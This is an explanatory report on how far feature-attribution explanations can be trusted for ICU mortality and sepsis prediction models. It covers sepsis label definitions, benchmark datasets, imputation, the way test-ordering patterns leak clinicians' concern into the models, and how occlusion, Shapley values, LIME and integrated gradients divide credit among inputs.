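# Explanation reliability in intensive-care mortality and sepsis prediction from irregularly sampled health records

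## Intensive-care prediction tasks, their data, and what an explanation is

Intensive care units keep electronic records of each patient's heart rate and blood pressure from the bedside monitor, laboratory results, drug doses and ventilator settings. Researchers train models on these records to estimate how likely a patient is to die, deteriorate or develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and some hospitals run such models on current patients. Staff can do little with a single risk estimate on its own, so developers usually attach an explanation, most often a short list of the measurements that raised or lowered the estimate.

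Suppose a 67-year-old woman is six hours into her intensive-care stay after bowel surgery when an alert appears. Her predicted sepsis risk is 0.31, above the hospital's threshold of 0.25, and the alert lists three reasons: lactate 3.8 mmol/L, heart rate 118 beats per minute, and age 67. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen, so a doctor would find the list sensible. But the doctor cannot tell from the alert whether the model used these values to arrive at 0.31. The lactate value may have had no effect, and the risk may have changed because someone ordered the test, which staff tend to do when they are worried. The alert would then be presenting the staff's own suspicion as a blood result.

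### The sepsis label

Sepsis has no definitive test. Singer, Deutschman and colleagues (2016), in *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)*, defined it as "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection". Nobody can measure a dysregulated response directly, so in practice they identified sepsis by suspected infection together with a rise of at least 2 points in the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score. Among hospital patients with suspected infection, those with a SOFA score of 2 or more had about a 10% risk of death.

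SOFA, which dates from 1996, gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points, for a total of 0 to 24. It scores the lungs on the ratio of oxygen in arterial blood to oxygen supplied, clotting on platelets, the liver on bilirubin, the circulation on blood pressure and the drugs that support it, the brain on the Glasgow Coma Scale, and the kidneys on creatinine or urine output. Creatinine scores 0 below 1.2 mg/dL, 1 from 1.2, 2 from 2.0, 3 from 3.5 and 4 above 5.0. A full score therefore needs four laboratory results. If nobody orders a bilirubin test, analysts commonly enter a normal value for the liver. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) updated the score and handled most missing values the same way. The new version keeps the six systems and the 24-point range but moves several thresholds. The public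 benchmarks predate it.

A good deal of public research on sepsis prediction uses labels from the PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2019, an open competition. Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2020), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*, describe how the organisers turned Sepsis-3 into clock times:

- Suspicion time is the earlier of the blood cultures and the intravenous antibiotics. If antibiotics came first, cultures must follow within 24 hours. If cultures came first, the antibiotic order must follow within 72 hours. Either way the antibiotics must run for at least 72 consecutive hours.
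- SOFA time is the moment the score has risen by 2 points within a 24-hour period.
- Onset is the earlier of suspicion time and SOFA time, provided that SOFA time falls no more than 24 hours before suspicion time and no more than 12 hours after it.

Suppose the woman's doctor sends blood cultures at hour 8 and starts a five-day course of antibiotics at hour 9. At hour 10, lab results show that her platelets have fallen from 160 to 140 thousand per microlitre (one point) and her creatinine has risen from 1.0 to 1.5 (another point). Suspicion time is hour 8, SOFA time is hour 10, and onset is hour 8. In the released files, the hourly label switches from 0 to 1 six hours before onset. Her label therefore switches at hour 2, and an alarm at hour 6 counts as correct.

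If the laboratory had run the blood tests at hour 21 and no sooner, SOFA time would come 13 hours after suspicion, and the same woman with the same infection would enter the dataset as not septic. She would also be recorded as not septic if the doctor had stopped the antibiotics after two days. So the label partly reflects what staff did, including some things they did after the prediction was made. A model trained on it learns to predict cultures, antibiotic courses and laboratory orders along with organ failure, and an accurate explanation of its output may have to mention them. Creatinine, platelets and bilirubin are both inputs to the model and components of the label, so some of their weight in an explanation may come from how SOFA is calculated.

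Other groups define sepsis differently. *Prediction of Sepsis in the Intensive Care Unit* uses a window from 48 hours before suspicion of infection to 24 hours after it, in which the woman's late blood tests would still count. The developers of COMPOSER, a live alert in San Diego, required at least four days of antibiotics, according to *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*. A Berlin dataset has no culture results, so *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* infers suspicion there from three days of antibiotics alone. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* found that such choices alter measured accuracy. Two sepsis models may also have different explanations because they learned different labels.

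### The benchmark tasks

MIMIC-III is a public database of intensive-care stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2017) built the standard prediction tasks on it in *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data*. They kept only adults and excluded hospital admissions with more than one intensive-care stay or a transfer between units. This left 42,276 stays from 33,798 patients, and the tasks use 17 clinical variables.

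| Task | When the model predicts | Event | Size | Event rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III in-hospital mortality | Once, from the first 48 hours | Death before hospital discharge | 21,139 stays | 13.23% |
| MIMIC-III decompensation | Every hour, from hour 4 | Death within the next 24 hours | 3,431,622 hours | 2.06% |
| PhysioNet 2019 sepsis | Every hour | Sepsis-3 onset, ideally 6 to 12 hours ahead | 40,336 patients | 7.3% of patients |

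The mortality task excludes patients whose stay was shorter than 48 hours, including those who died on the first day. The decompensation task is closer to what a bedside alarm does, but it is harder to judge from summary metrics. The best model of Harutyunyan and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.91, meaning it had a 91% chance of ranking a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. But when they plotted its hourly output for 100 patients who had died, the predicted risk in many cases rose only in the last few hours, and in a few it never rose. An explanation that exposed such failures would be useful.

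The PhysioNet organisers released records from Beth Israel Deaconess and from Emory University Hospital in Atlanta, collected over roughly the preceding decade. They held back another 24,819 patients for testing, some from a third, unnamed hospital system, where submissions generally did much worse. Each hour of a released record has 40 variables: eight vital signs, 26 laboratory values and six demographic or administrative fields. Reyna and colleagues excluded patients with fewer than eight hours of data or with sepsis onset in the first four hours, and cut long stays at two weeks. *Exploring a global interpretation mechanism for deep learning networks when predicting sepsis* reports that 2,932 of the released patients were septic.

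Entrants had to give a yes or no for every hour. The scoring rule rewarded a yes from 12 hours before onset to 3 hours after it, with the largest reward at 6 hours before, and deducted a little for each false alarm. A program that always answered no scored 0, and a perfect one scored 1.

Many later papers use the same files for an easier task. Nie, Wu and Kuo (2026), in *A Statistical Approach for Modeling Irregular Multivariate Time Series with Missing Observations*, label each whole stay as septic or not, to match earlier studies. An explanation of that prediction applies to the whole stay, so it cannot explain an alarm at hour 6. The Boston hospital supplies both MIMIC-III and half of the PhysioNet sources, so agreement between the two benchmarks is weaker evidence than it would be if their data came from separate hospitals.

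Three other databases come up often:

- MIMIC-IV is the Boston hospital's successor to MIMIC-III, with admissions from 2008 onwards. Huang, Yang and Rahmani (2025), in *MIMIC-Sepsis*, drew a benchmark of 35,239 sepsis stays from it.
- eICU pools stays from more than 200 hospitals across the United States in 2014 and 2015.
- HiRID comes from Bern University Hospital in Switzerland and stores many monitor readings every two minutes.

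### Mostly empty tables

The PhysioNet 2019 records can be arranged as a table with one row per patient-hour and one column per variable. *Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) reports that 71.9% of the cells are missing across 1,552,210 patient-hours and 39 variables. Fields such as age, which are nearly always present, lower that average. Of the 26 laboratory variables, 25 are missing in more than 90% of hours, and glucose is missing in 83%. The median gap between consecutive laboratory measurements was 5 hours, and the longest was 326 hours, nearly two weeks.

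Missing data follow a different pattern in MIMIC-III, where most of the 17 variables are recorded at least once in nearly every stay. However, *Peeking into a black box* found no capillary refill measurement in 98.1% of stays during the first 48 hours, and no value for the fraction of inspired oxygen in 70.5%.

Some values are missing by accident, such as when a monitor comes unplugged. Most missing laboratory values are missing because nobody thought the test necessary, and that judgement is itself informative. Most models cannot take a blank as input, so somebody has to decide what to put in its place.

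### Three ways to feed the record to a model

In the first six hours, staff measured the woman's lactate once and recorded her heart rate every hour except the fifth, when she was away for a scan.

| Hour | Heart rate, measured | Lactate, measured | Heart rate, filled | Lactate, filled | Heart-rate flag | Lactate flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | – | 92 | 1.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 96 | – | 96 | 1.8 | 1 | 0 |
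| 3 | 104 | – | 104 | 1.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 110 | 3.8 | 110 | 3.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | – | – | 110 | 3.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 118 | – | 118 | 3.8 | 1 | 0 |

**Hourly grid with imputation.** Imputation fills unmeasured cells with values. The filled columns use forward filling, which repeats the patient's last measured value. Before the first measurement, they use a population median (here 1.8 for lactate). The model receives only those 12 numbers. Harutyunyan and colleagues use a preset "normal" value instead of the median, while *Multi-Modal Contrastive Learning for Online Clinical Time-Series Applications* (2024) uses the population mean. Huang and colleagues use four-hour blocks and stop carrying a value forward after a time that depends on the variable.

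This format complicates explanations because only six of the 12 numbers are new measurements. Three more repeat earlier measurements, and the other three are not in the patient's chart. The lactate of 1.8 at hour 2, for example, is the median of other patients' values. If a method gives that cell a negative attribution, the doctor may read in the alert that a normal lactate lowered the risk, although the patient had no such measurement. The 3.8 fills three cells, so one blood sample can receive attribution three times.

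**Grid with measurement flags.** The last two columns of the table hold a 1 where staff measured the variable in that hour and a 0 where they did not. Adding them gives the model 24 numbers and lets it distinguish a lactate of 1.8 measured by the laboratory from one filled in with the median. Harutyunyan and colleagues use this format, and their 17 variables with flags take up 76 inputs per hour because categorical variables need several inputs each. A mortality prediction from 48 hours of data therefore has 3,648 inputs, while an on-screen explanation has room for perhaps five lines.

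With flags, this compression involves a choice that the reader of the alert never sees. Lactate now has two attributions in each hour, one for the value and one for the flag. If the software adds them and prints "lactate", the doctor cannot tell whether the attribution reflects a high result or just the fact that a test was done.

**List of events.** The model can also take the measurements as they came, each as a time in hours, a variable and a value:

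(0.3, heart rate, 92), (1.2, heart rate, 96), (2.2, heart rate, 104), (3.5, heart rate, 110), (3.7, lactate, 3.8), (5.4, heart rate, 118)

*Set Functions for Time Series* (Horn, Moor and colleagues, 2020) presents a model of this type. A small network turns each event into a vector, the model takes a weighted average of the vectors, and a second network converts the average into a prediction. The weights give an importance value for each observation. The model uses no filled-in values, so credit always goes to an actual measurement. However, a model may well assign a lower risk because nobody has ordered a lactate test, and the list has no entry to which that effect could be credited.

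The choice of imputation method also changes which patients trigger an alert. Siddappa and colleagues trained the same type of model, with the same settings, on ten versions of the PhysioNet 2019 records: nine with missing values filled in by different methods and one with them left blank. Each pipeline then flagged the riskiest 10% of 12,101 held-out patients. Forward filling disagreed with each of the other methods on about four in ten flagged patients. Most pairs of the other imputation methods did not differ significantly in AUROC, but their lists of flagged patients still differed substantially. An explanation can only describe one pipeline's prediction, and another pipeline with the same AUROC might not have flagged this woman.

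### What would make the explanation good

An attribution is a number for each input that gives how much it raised or lowered one prediction. Take a model simple enough to check by hand:

score = −2.56 + 0.02 × (heart rate − 80) + 1.0 × (1 if the last six hours contain a lactate result, otherwise 0)

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

With a heart rate of 118 and one lactate result, the woman's score is −2.56 + 0.76 + 1.0 = −0.80, and her risk is 0.31. Compared with a patient whose heart rate is 80 and who has had no lactate test, her heart rate contributes 0.76 and having a lactate test contributes 1.0. The lactate value and her age contribute nothing. Her risk would still be 0.31 if the lactate result had been a healthy 1.0, but it would be 0.14 if nobody had ordered the test. Real models are too complex to read this way, which is why attribution methods exist and why people disagree about them.

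**Faithfulness** is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. For this model, a faithful explanation is "a lactate test took place, +1.0; heart rate 118, +0.76". Its plausibility is low because ordering a blood test does not cause sepsis, and a doctor might mistake the explanation for a software fault.

**Plausibility** is agreement with medical knowledge. The alert on the woman's screen gives three highly plausible reasons: raised lactate, a fast heart rate and advanced age. It is still unfaithful, because two of those reasons played no part in the calculation. Doctors can judge plausibility without access to the model, so their approval doesn't show that an explanation is faithful.

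**Stability** is whether the explanation stays the same when nothing relevant has changed, for example when someone reruns the explanation software on the same record. Software that printed "lactate, heart rate, age" for every patient would be perfectly stable but would not be faithful. A faithful explanation can also be unstable. If a model's predicted risk jumps when the heart rate passes 118, a faithful explanation will change between 118 and 119 beats per minute, although that difference has no clinical meaning. The fault is in the model, and smoothing the explanation would hide it.

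**Usefulness** is whether an explanation helps a clinician make better decisions than the risk alone would, such as checking a patient more quickly, starting or withholding a treatment, or recognising a false alarm. An explanation can be faithful, stable and plausible without being useful. "On a ventilator, receiving norepinephrine" may be why a model gives a high risk of death, but the nurse who set up the infusion already knows this. An unfaithful explanation can also help by luck. If the explanation cites "lactate 3.8", a number the model never used, and the woman's doctor repeats the test and gets 6.1, the woman may be treated an hour sooner.

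## What the pattern of measurement tells a model

The woman's risk of 0.31 depended on someone having ordered a lactate test, whatever the result. In real hospital records, a test order is useful for prediction because it reveals the staff's worry before the laboratory reports a result. This is called informative measurement, and it is visible even in crude counts. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, looked at the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Anaesthetists grade patients' general health from class 1 (healthy) upwards, and class 4 means a severe disease that constantly threatens life. Class 4 patients had laboratory results on about five times as many days as class 1 patients.

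### Timing against results

A count like that shows that sick patients get more tests, but not whether knowing that a test was ordered helps a model that already has the result. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) compared the value of test orders and test results for prediction. They used records from all 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals in the year from July 2005, covering 272 types of laboratory test. For each patient and type of test, they picked one result at random, along with the previous result of that type if there was one. They then predicted whether the patient would be alive three years later.

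Two sets of models received the patient's age, sex and race. One set also received the test result, meaning the number and the laboratory's "high" or "low" mark. The other received the timing instead, meaning the hour of the day, the day of the week and the hours since the previous test of the same type. For 174 types of test, the result, the timing or both improved prediction compared with using age, sex and race alone. Timing predicted better than the result for 118 of these (68%).

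Patients with a normal white blood cell count can have lower survival than patients with an abnormal one, depending on when they were tested. Of the patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% were alive three years later. Among patients tested at 4 pm, the figure was 93.0% for those with a low count and 91.4% for those with a high one. The gap was wider when patients were grouped by the time since their previous test. Survival was 78.9% for patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous one, and 95.3% for those with a high count at least a year after theirs. Doctors seldom repeat a blood count within a day unless they think the patient is ill.

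A test order does not always indicate a sicker patient. Agniel and colleagues found that having had a test, whatever the result, was associated with a higher chance of death for 211 of 272 test types and a lower chance for 22. Those 22 include cholesterol and prostate tests, which doctors order at routine check-ups.

The 68% probably overstates how useful timing is in intensive care. The Boston patients included people who came only for a clinic visit, and a blood test at 4 am largely identifies those in a hospital bed. Agniel and colleagues found that clinical setting explained some, but not all, of the effect of the hour. An intensive-care model distinguishes only among inpatients. Each Boston model was also designed to use a single type of test, whereas a sepsis model has dozens of variables and other ways to recognise a sick patient.

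The breakdown by test matters more for explanations than the overall share does. For lactate, troponin (a marker of heart damage) and oxygen in arterial blood, the result predicted survival better than the timing did. Timing was the better predictor for creatinine, platelets and total bilirubin, which are three of the four laboratory results in the SOFA score. A doctor therefore has more reason to ask whether the model responded to the result itself when an alert lists "creatinine" than when it lists "lactate". For all of these tests, a model given both the result and the timing predicted survival better than a model given either alone, so an accurate model can be expected to use both.

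### Orders inside intensive care

The review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* reports that hospital staff usually collect blood early in the morning so that results are ready for the ward round three or four hours later. Samples taken at other times more often come from patients whose condition has worsened. In an intensive care unit, a creatinine test at 4 am may therefore reflect only routine, while one at 4 pm may mean that staff are worried about the patient. This is the reverse of the pattern across the Boston hospitals.

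The review also reports that researchers first attributed a 24-hour rise and fall in critically ill patients' glucose levels to the body clock. Later work traced at least part of this pattern to staff sampling sicker patients more often. Specialists with the full dataset mistook staff behaviour for physiology, so a doctor reading a three-item list at the bedside can make the same mistake.

Chung, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MILM*, trained a language model to predict death in hospital or a long stay from the first 24 hours of each intensive-care stay, written out as text with a time, name and value for every laboratory test and clinical note. In the first stage of training they removed the values, leaving only the pattern of orders. The model could read that staff had measured glucose at 0.88 hours and the anion gap, another blood result, at 3.80 hours, but not the values. After this stage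 it predicted substantially better from the orders alone than the untrained language model did, in both MIMIC-IV and eICU. The second stage restored the values. The final model reached an AUROC of 0.813 for death in MIMIC-IV, against 0.808 for a version that skipped the first stage. In eICU the figures were 0.725 and 0.711.

So the orders carry information, but this information added little when the model also had the values. When Chung and colleagues deleted the values at test time, the version that had skipped the first stage did no better in MIMIC-IV than the untrained language model. That version may have learned to rely on the values, or it may have performed badly because it had never seen records in that format.

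Chung and colleagues also ran a test closer to live use. MIMIC-IV records when staff took each sample and when the result reached the database, and at the 24-hour mark some results were still pending. They compared deleting these tests from the record with keeping their names and times but no values. Keeping them raised the AUROC for death from 0.795 to 0.803, about as much as repeated training runs differed. For length of stay, it lowered the AUROC from 0.776 to 0.771. The gain for death is small and uncertain, but an explanation of such a model's prediction could list "bicarbonate" as a reason while the sample is still in the laboratory, even though a reader would assume the result was known.

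Worry is only one of the things that lead to a test. Pradhan, Haug and Abu Hussein (2025), in *Potential source of bias in AI models*, studied lactate tests in 15,601 MIMIC-IV patients with sepsis. They expected testing to differ by race, sex and command of English, and were concerned that models would learn the differences. After adjustment for severity of illness and other factors, the differences were mostly small or absent:

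- Black patients had 19% higher odds of a lactate test on the first day. The other minority groups did not differ from white patients.
- Among patients tested on the first day, women had 6% fewer repeat tests than men, and privately insured patients had 7% more than others.
- Patients whose admission was planned had 70% more repeat tests.

The figure for planned admissions matters most for explanations. Many planned intensive-care stays follow major surgery, where repeated lactate tests are often routine, so a run of them probably reflects the operation more than a clinician's concern. A model can learn to distinguish routine tests from those prompted by concern if its inputs include the reason for admission, but an explanation that shows only the word "lactate" doesn't tell the reader which kind the model detected.

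### Biology or care intensity

In 2026 a preregistered study asked how much sepsis models depend on this signal. Its investigators suspected that the models mostly learn "care intensity", the amount of ordering that clinicians do for patients they already believe to be ill, and pick up few independent signs of disease. They registered four tests of this hypothesis, with thresholds, on the Open Science Framework on 11 March, before they had access to any data. The main analysis used 65,241 adult stays from MIMIC-IV. The tests were:

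1. How far three definitions of sepsis agree on who has it: Sepsis-3, the older Sepsis-2, and SEP-1, which US Medicare uses to judge hospitals.
2. How much accuracy a model loses without the features that stand for care intensity.
3. How well those features predict sepsis by themselves, with an AUROC above 0.70 counting in favour of the hypothesis.
4. Whether a model can distinguish patients in synthetic records made to match only the distribution of care intensity.

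None of the four supported the hypothesis. Biological features predicted the Sepsis-3 label with an AUROC of 0.901, and removing the care-intensity features lowered the AUROC by 0.0027. The care-intensity features alone reached 0.660 in a logistic regression, the model the investigators had chosen in advance. XGBoost, a more flexible model, reached 0.729 with the same features, which would have passed the threshold, but it was a secondary check.

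The investigators then repeated the analysis on other databases without preregistered criteria. In eICU, with 136,864 stays at 208 hospitals, removing the care-intensity features lowered performance by 0.076, about 28 times the drop in MIMIC-IV. They suggest that the MIMIC-IV result, from Boston, may hold only for academic centres with very sick patients. Community hospitals may well differ in this way, but the gap could also come from how infection is labelled. eICU records cultures for only a small fraction of patients, so researchers commonly infer suspected infection from repeated doses of antibiotics. A label based on treatment will be easier to predict from the intensity of care, even if the models and patients are the same. Pooling 208 hospitals with different testing habits could also increase the drop.

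The definitions themselves agreed poorly. The number of patients who met both a clinical definition of sepsis and SEP-1, divided by the number who met at least one of them, averaged about 0.32 in MIMIC-IV and 0.20 across the multi-hospital data. An explanation that is accurate for a model trained on one definition may be of little help to a hospital that uses the other.

### Why removal can miss a signal

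A loss of 0.0027 looks like proof that the MIMIC-IV models ignore care intensity. It is weaker than that, because doctors order tests in response to signs that are also in the record. Imagine a unit where staff draw a lactate sample whenever a patient's heart rate reaches 110, and at no other time. The columns "heart rate reached 110" and "lactate drawn" are then identical, and these three models give every patient the same risk:

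- Model A: score = −2 + 2 × (heart rate reached 110)
- Model B: score = −2 + 2 × (lactate drawn)
- Model C: score = −2 + 1 × (heart rate reached 110) + 1 × (lactate drawn)

Deleting the lactate column and retraining always produces model A, with no loss in AUROC. Yet a faithful explanation of model B would name only the lactate order. Retraining without a feature measures how much that feature adds to the others, whereas an explanation has to describe how much the model in use relies on it. When two features overlap, the model may rely on either one entirely, partly or not at all. The overlap is looser in real intensive-care units, but a doctor who orders a lactate test has usually seen a fast pulse or low blood pressure first.

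Imputation can also reveal whether a test was done. The woman's lactate column held a filled-in value of exactly 1.8 until her first test. A model that splits patients by thresholds can learn that exactly 1.8 nearly always means "not tested". It can learn this even without the measurement flags, so a feature that looks biological can still reflect the pattern of care.

The label also gives biological features an advantage, since part of the 0.901 may come from a model reconstructing the SOFA score. Conversely, doctors place orders in response to a patient's physiology, so the care-only AUROCs of 0.660 and 0.729 partly reflect what the vital signs had already shown them. Even so, the pattern of care in MIMIC-IV carried information that a model could use.

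The study suggests that a developer working with data like MIMIC-IV could leave out the care-intensity features, lose almost no accuracy, and have fewer explanations that mix a test's result with the decision to order it. In data like eICU, leaving them out would reduce accuracy by 0.076, which few developers would accept.

### Concern handed back as news

Accuracy over a whole stay also doesn't show when a model's predictions become accurate. An early warning is most useful before anyone has acted, and *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested how well the widely used Epic sepsis model predicts sepsis before treatment begins. The model, supplied by the records company Epic, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. The study covered 77,582 stays on ordinary wards and in intensive care at the University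 of Michigan's hospital, and 3,766 of them involved sepsis.

The researchers treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that staff suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of septic stays, this order came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. A lactate test was the first order in 47.1% of septic stays, about twice the share for antibiotics. The researchers then scored the model on three sets of predictions, using the hospital's alert threshold of 6.

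| Predictions counted | AUROC | Septic stays flagged | Flagged stays that were septic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all stays, so a flag raised before the first order was about as likely to be correct as picking a patient at random. Counting only predictions made before the blood culture order lowered the AUROC the most, to 0.53, whereas the same restriction for fluid orders left it at 0.61.

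Some of the fall occurs because half the septic patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, and any model has less data early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues also used each stay's highest score, and a short window gives a patient fewer chances of a high one, which may help to explain a figure below 0.5. But the fall is too large to dismiss, and the model's 0.87 is very little evidence of how useful it would be to a doctor who did not yet suspect sepsis. Donna Tjandra, a co-author, says in Smith's article *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that data from after doctors suspect sepsis "can make the model's performance appear strong".

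The Michigan and MIMIC-IV results are compatible because they concern different things. The Michigan result is about a single commercial model on all wards, scored against the moment of suspicion. The MIMIC-IV result is about what models can learn from intensive-care data without the ordering features. Neither result shows whether it is a fault for a model to use the orders.

There is a good case for letting a model use the pattern of test orders. A doctor who orders a test at an odd hour has seen the patient, noticed a grey face or a confused answer, and compared her with hundreds of others. Little of that reaches the record in any other form, so a model that ignored the order would lose that information. A senior doctor covering several units overnight doesn't know which patients the junior staff are worried about, and a risk score that reflects their orders could help her decide where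 to go first. When mortality predictions are used to compare hospitals or plan beds, they don't need to add to what clinicians already know.

The case against using the pattern of measurement as a predictor is strongest for early warning. The person most likely to read a sepsis alert is the doctor treating the patient, who ordered the test and learns nothing from a risk score based on that order. The alert may even do harm, because the doctor can take it as a second opinion and become more confident when it only reflects her own earlier guess.

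### What "lactate" should mean on the alert

The two readings need different explanations. Without the lactate order, the toy model's risk estimate for the woman would have been 0.14, too low for an alert. But the alert listed the result, "lactate 3.8 mmol/L".

If the order is a legitimate clue, the explanation should name it, for example "staff ordered a lactate test at 3.7 hours". The overnight doctor can then ask the colleague who ordered the test what worried her, and the colleague can recognise the reason as her own and discount it. If the aim is to warn staff of something they have not noticed, clear wording is not enough. The alert should also show the risk without the order, or the developer should exclude such orders from the model, which in this example would have meant no alert.

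A third possibility is that the model did respond to the value of 3.8, in which case the explanation should read "lactate 3.8 mmol/L". This is quite likely for a well-built model, because Agniel and colleagues found that lactate's value predicted survival better than its timing. Most models will have used both value and timing, and how much an explanation attributes to each depends on what the method substitutes for a missing test. An explanation that lists only "lactate" does not distinguish these cases, although the doctor would need to act differently in each.

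Patients without a test get no line of explanation. Suppose the man in the next bed also has a heart rate of 118, but nobody has suspected sepsis or ordered a lactate test. The toy model puts his risk at 0.14, so the software raises no alert. His predicted risk is lower than hers only because the test wasn't ordered, but no one on the unit will see that reason because the software explains only the alerts it raises.

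## How explanation methods assign credit to measurements

An alert has room for only a few lines, so its software needs a rule for dividing the risk among the measurements. Several rules are in common use, and they often give different results. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, because each compares the patient's record with some alternative, and the alternatives differ. Two methods can therefore explain the same prediction differently without either being faulty.

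The woman's fourth hour is enough to show most of the differences. Staff measured a heart rate of 110, up from 104, and her first lactate, 3.8, where the table had held a filled-in 1.8. Suppose the hospital has replaced the toy model with a neural network that also reaches a risk of 0.31 at hour 6. Its risk for hour 4 depends on which of the two new results it receives:

| New results received | Heart rate input | Lactate input | Risk |
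|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 104 | 1.8 | 0.08 |
| Heart rate only | 110 | 1.8 | 0.11 |
| Lactate only | 104 | 3.8 | 0.16 |
| Both | 110 | 3.8 | 0.23 |

Together, the two results raise the risk by 0.15. Heart rate alone raises it by 0.03 and lactate alone by 0.08, for a total of 0.11. The remaining 0.04 appears only when both are high, and the methods differ in how they assign it.

### Taking measurements away

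Feature occlusion, the simplest method, takes away one input at a time:

credit of input i = f(x) − f(x without i)

Here f is the model, x is the patient's record, and "x without i" is the same record with a substitute in place of input i. The example substitutes the previous value. Common versions substitute zero or random noise. In *What went wrong and when?*, Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020) added a version that draws the substitute from the variable's values in the training data.

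Occlusion gives heart rate 0.23 − 0.16 = 0.07 and lactate 0.23 − 0.11 = 0.12. Each number is how much lower the predicted risk would be without that result. The numbers are not shares of the rise in risk, which was 0.15. They add up to 0.19 because occlusion counts the extra 0.04 twice.

Removing one result at a time can also give too little credit. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.23 if either of two results is high and 0.08 if neither is. When both are high, removing one doesn't change the prediction, so both get zero credit and the alert has no reasons to list. This can easily happen in intensive care, where signs of illness overlap a good deal.

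The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids both problems. It adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes:

φⱼ = (1/D) × Σ [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)] / C(D − 1, |S|)

φⱼ is the credit of input j, and D is the number of inputs. The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out j, |S| is the number of inputs in that set, and C(D − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. v(S) is the model's output when it receives only the inputs in S.

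Heart rate adds 0.03 if it goes in first and 0.07 if it goes in second, so its credit is the average, 0.05. Lactate adds 0.08 if it goes in first and 0.12 if it goes in second, so its credit is 0.10. The credits sum to 0.15, with the shared 0.04 split equally. In the either-or model, each result would get 0.075. The Shapley value therefore divides the whole change fairly, but it doesn't show what would happen without one particular result.

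The hard part is v(S), because a model with a fixed number of inputs cannot receive "only" some of them. Sarpong and Commey list three usual solutions:

- put in a fixed reference value for each missing input;
- average over values from other patients, whatever the known inputs are;
- average over values that tend to occur alongside the known inputs.

The second and third give the same credits only if the variables are independent, and heart rate and lactate are not. Sarpong and Commey also warn against reading credits as causes. A credit of 0.10 for lactate describes the model and does not mean that lowering the woman's lactate would cut her real risk by ten percentage points.

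An exact calculation needs the model's output for 2^D sets of inputs. For the MIMIC-III mortality task, with 3,648 inputs, that number has 1,099 digits. Software therefore draws N random orderings and averages over those:

φ̂ⱼ = (1/N) × Σ [v(P ∪ {j}) − v(P)]

The sum runs over the sampled orderings, and P is the set of inputs that come before j in each. SHAP, the most widely used family of explanation software, includes several such approximations.

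### Straight lines and slopes

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, replaces the model with a simple one that is roughly right near this patient. The software makes many altered copies of the record, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted linear regression by minimising

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − w₀ − w₁z₁ − … − w_D z_D]²

Each z is an altered copy of the record, with zᵢ = 1 if input i kept its real value and 0 if it did not. The weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the real record. The fitted slopes w₁ to w_D are the credits, and w₀ is a constant. LIME usually also limits the number of nonzero slopes to keep the list of credited inputs short.

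With equal weights on the four rows of the table, the slopes are 0.05 for heart rate and 0.10 for lactate, the same as the Shapley values. The fitted line is off by 0.01 on every row. For the actual patient, for example, it gives 0.22 and the model gives 0.23. As the weight on the "neither" row falls towards zero, the slopes approach 0.07 and 0.12, which are the occlusion credits. The choice of weights, which few users look at, can therefore change what LIME measures.

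Integrated gradients is designed for neural networks and uses slopes of the model itself. A slope is how fast the output changes as one input changes. Slopes at the patient's own values can mislead. If a model's risk rises with lactate up to 4 and then levels off, a patient with a lactate of 6 is on the flat part, where the slope is zero, and lactate would get no credit. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this by adding up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline record to the real one:

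creditᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the model, x is the patient's record, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient. ∂F/∂xᵢ is the slope for input i. The credits sum to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between this patient's risk and the baseline's.

On the toy model, with a baseline of heart rate 80 and no lactate test, integrated gradients attributes 0.103 of the woman's risk to heart rate and 0.135 to the lactate test. The Shapley values are the same to three decimals. But the two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model whose output is the smaller of two inputs. Both inputs are 0 at the baseline, and the patient's values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one along the whole line from the baseline to the patient, while the Shapley value gives each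 input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

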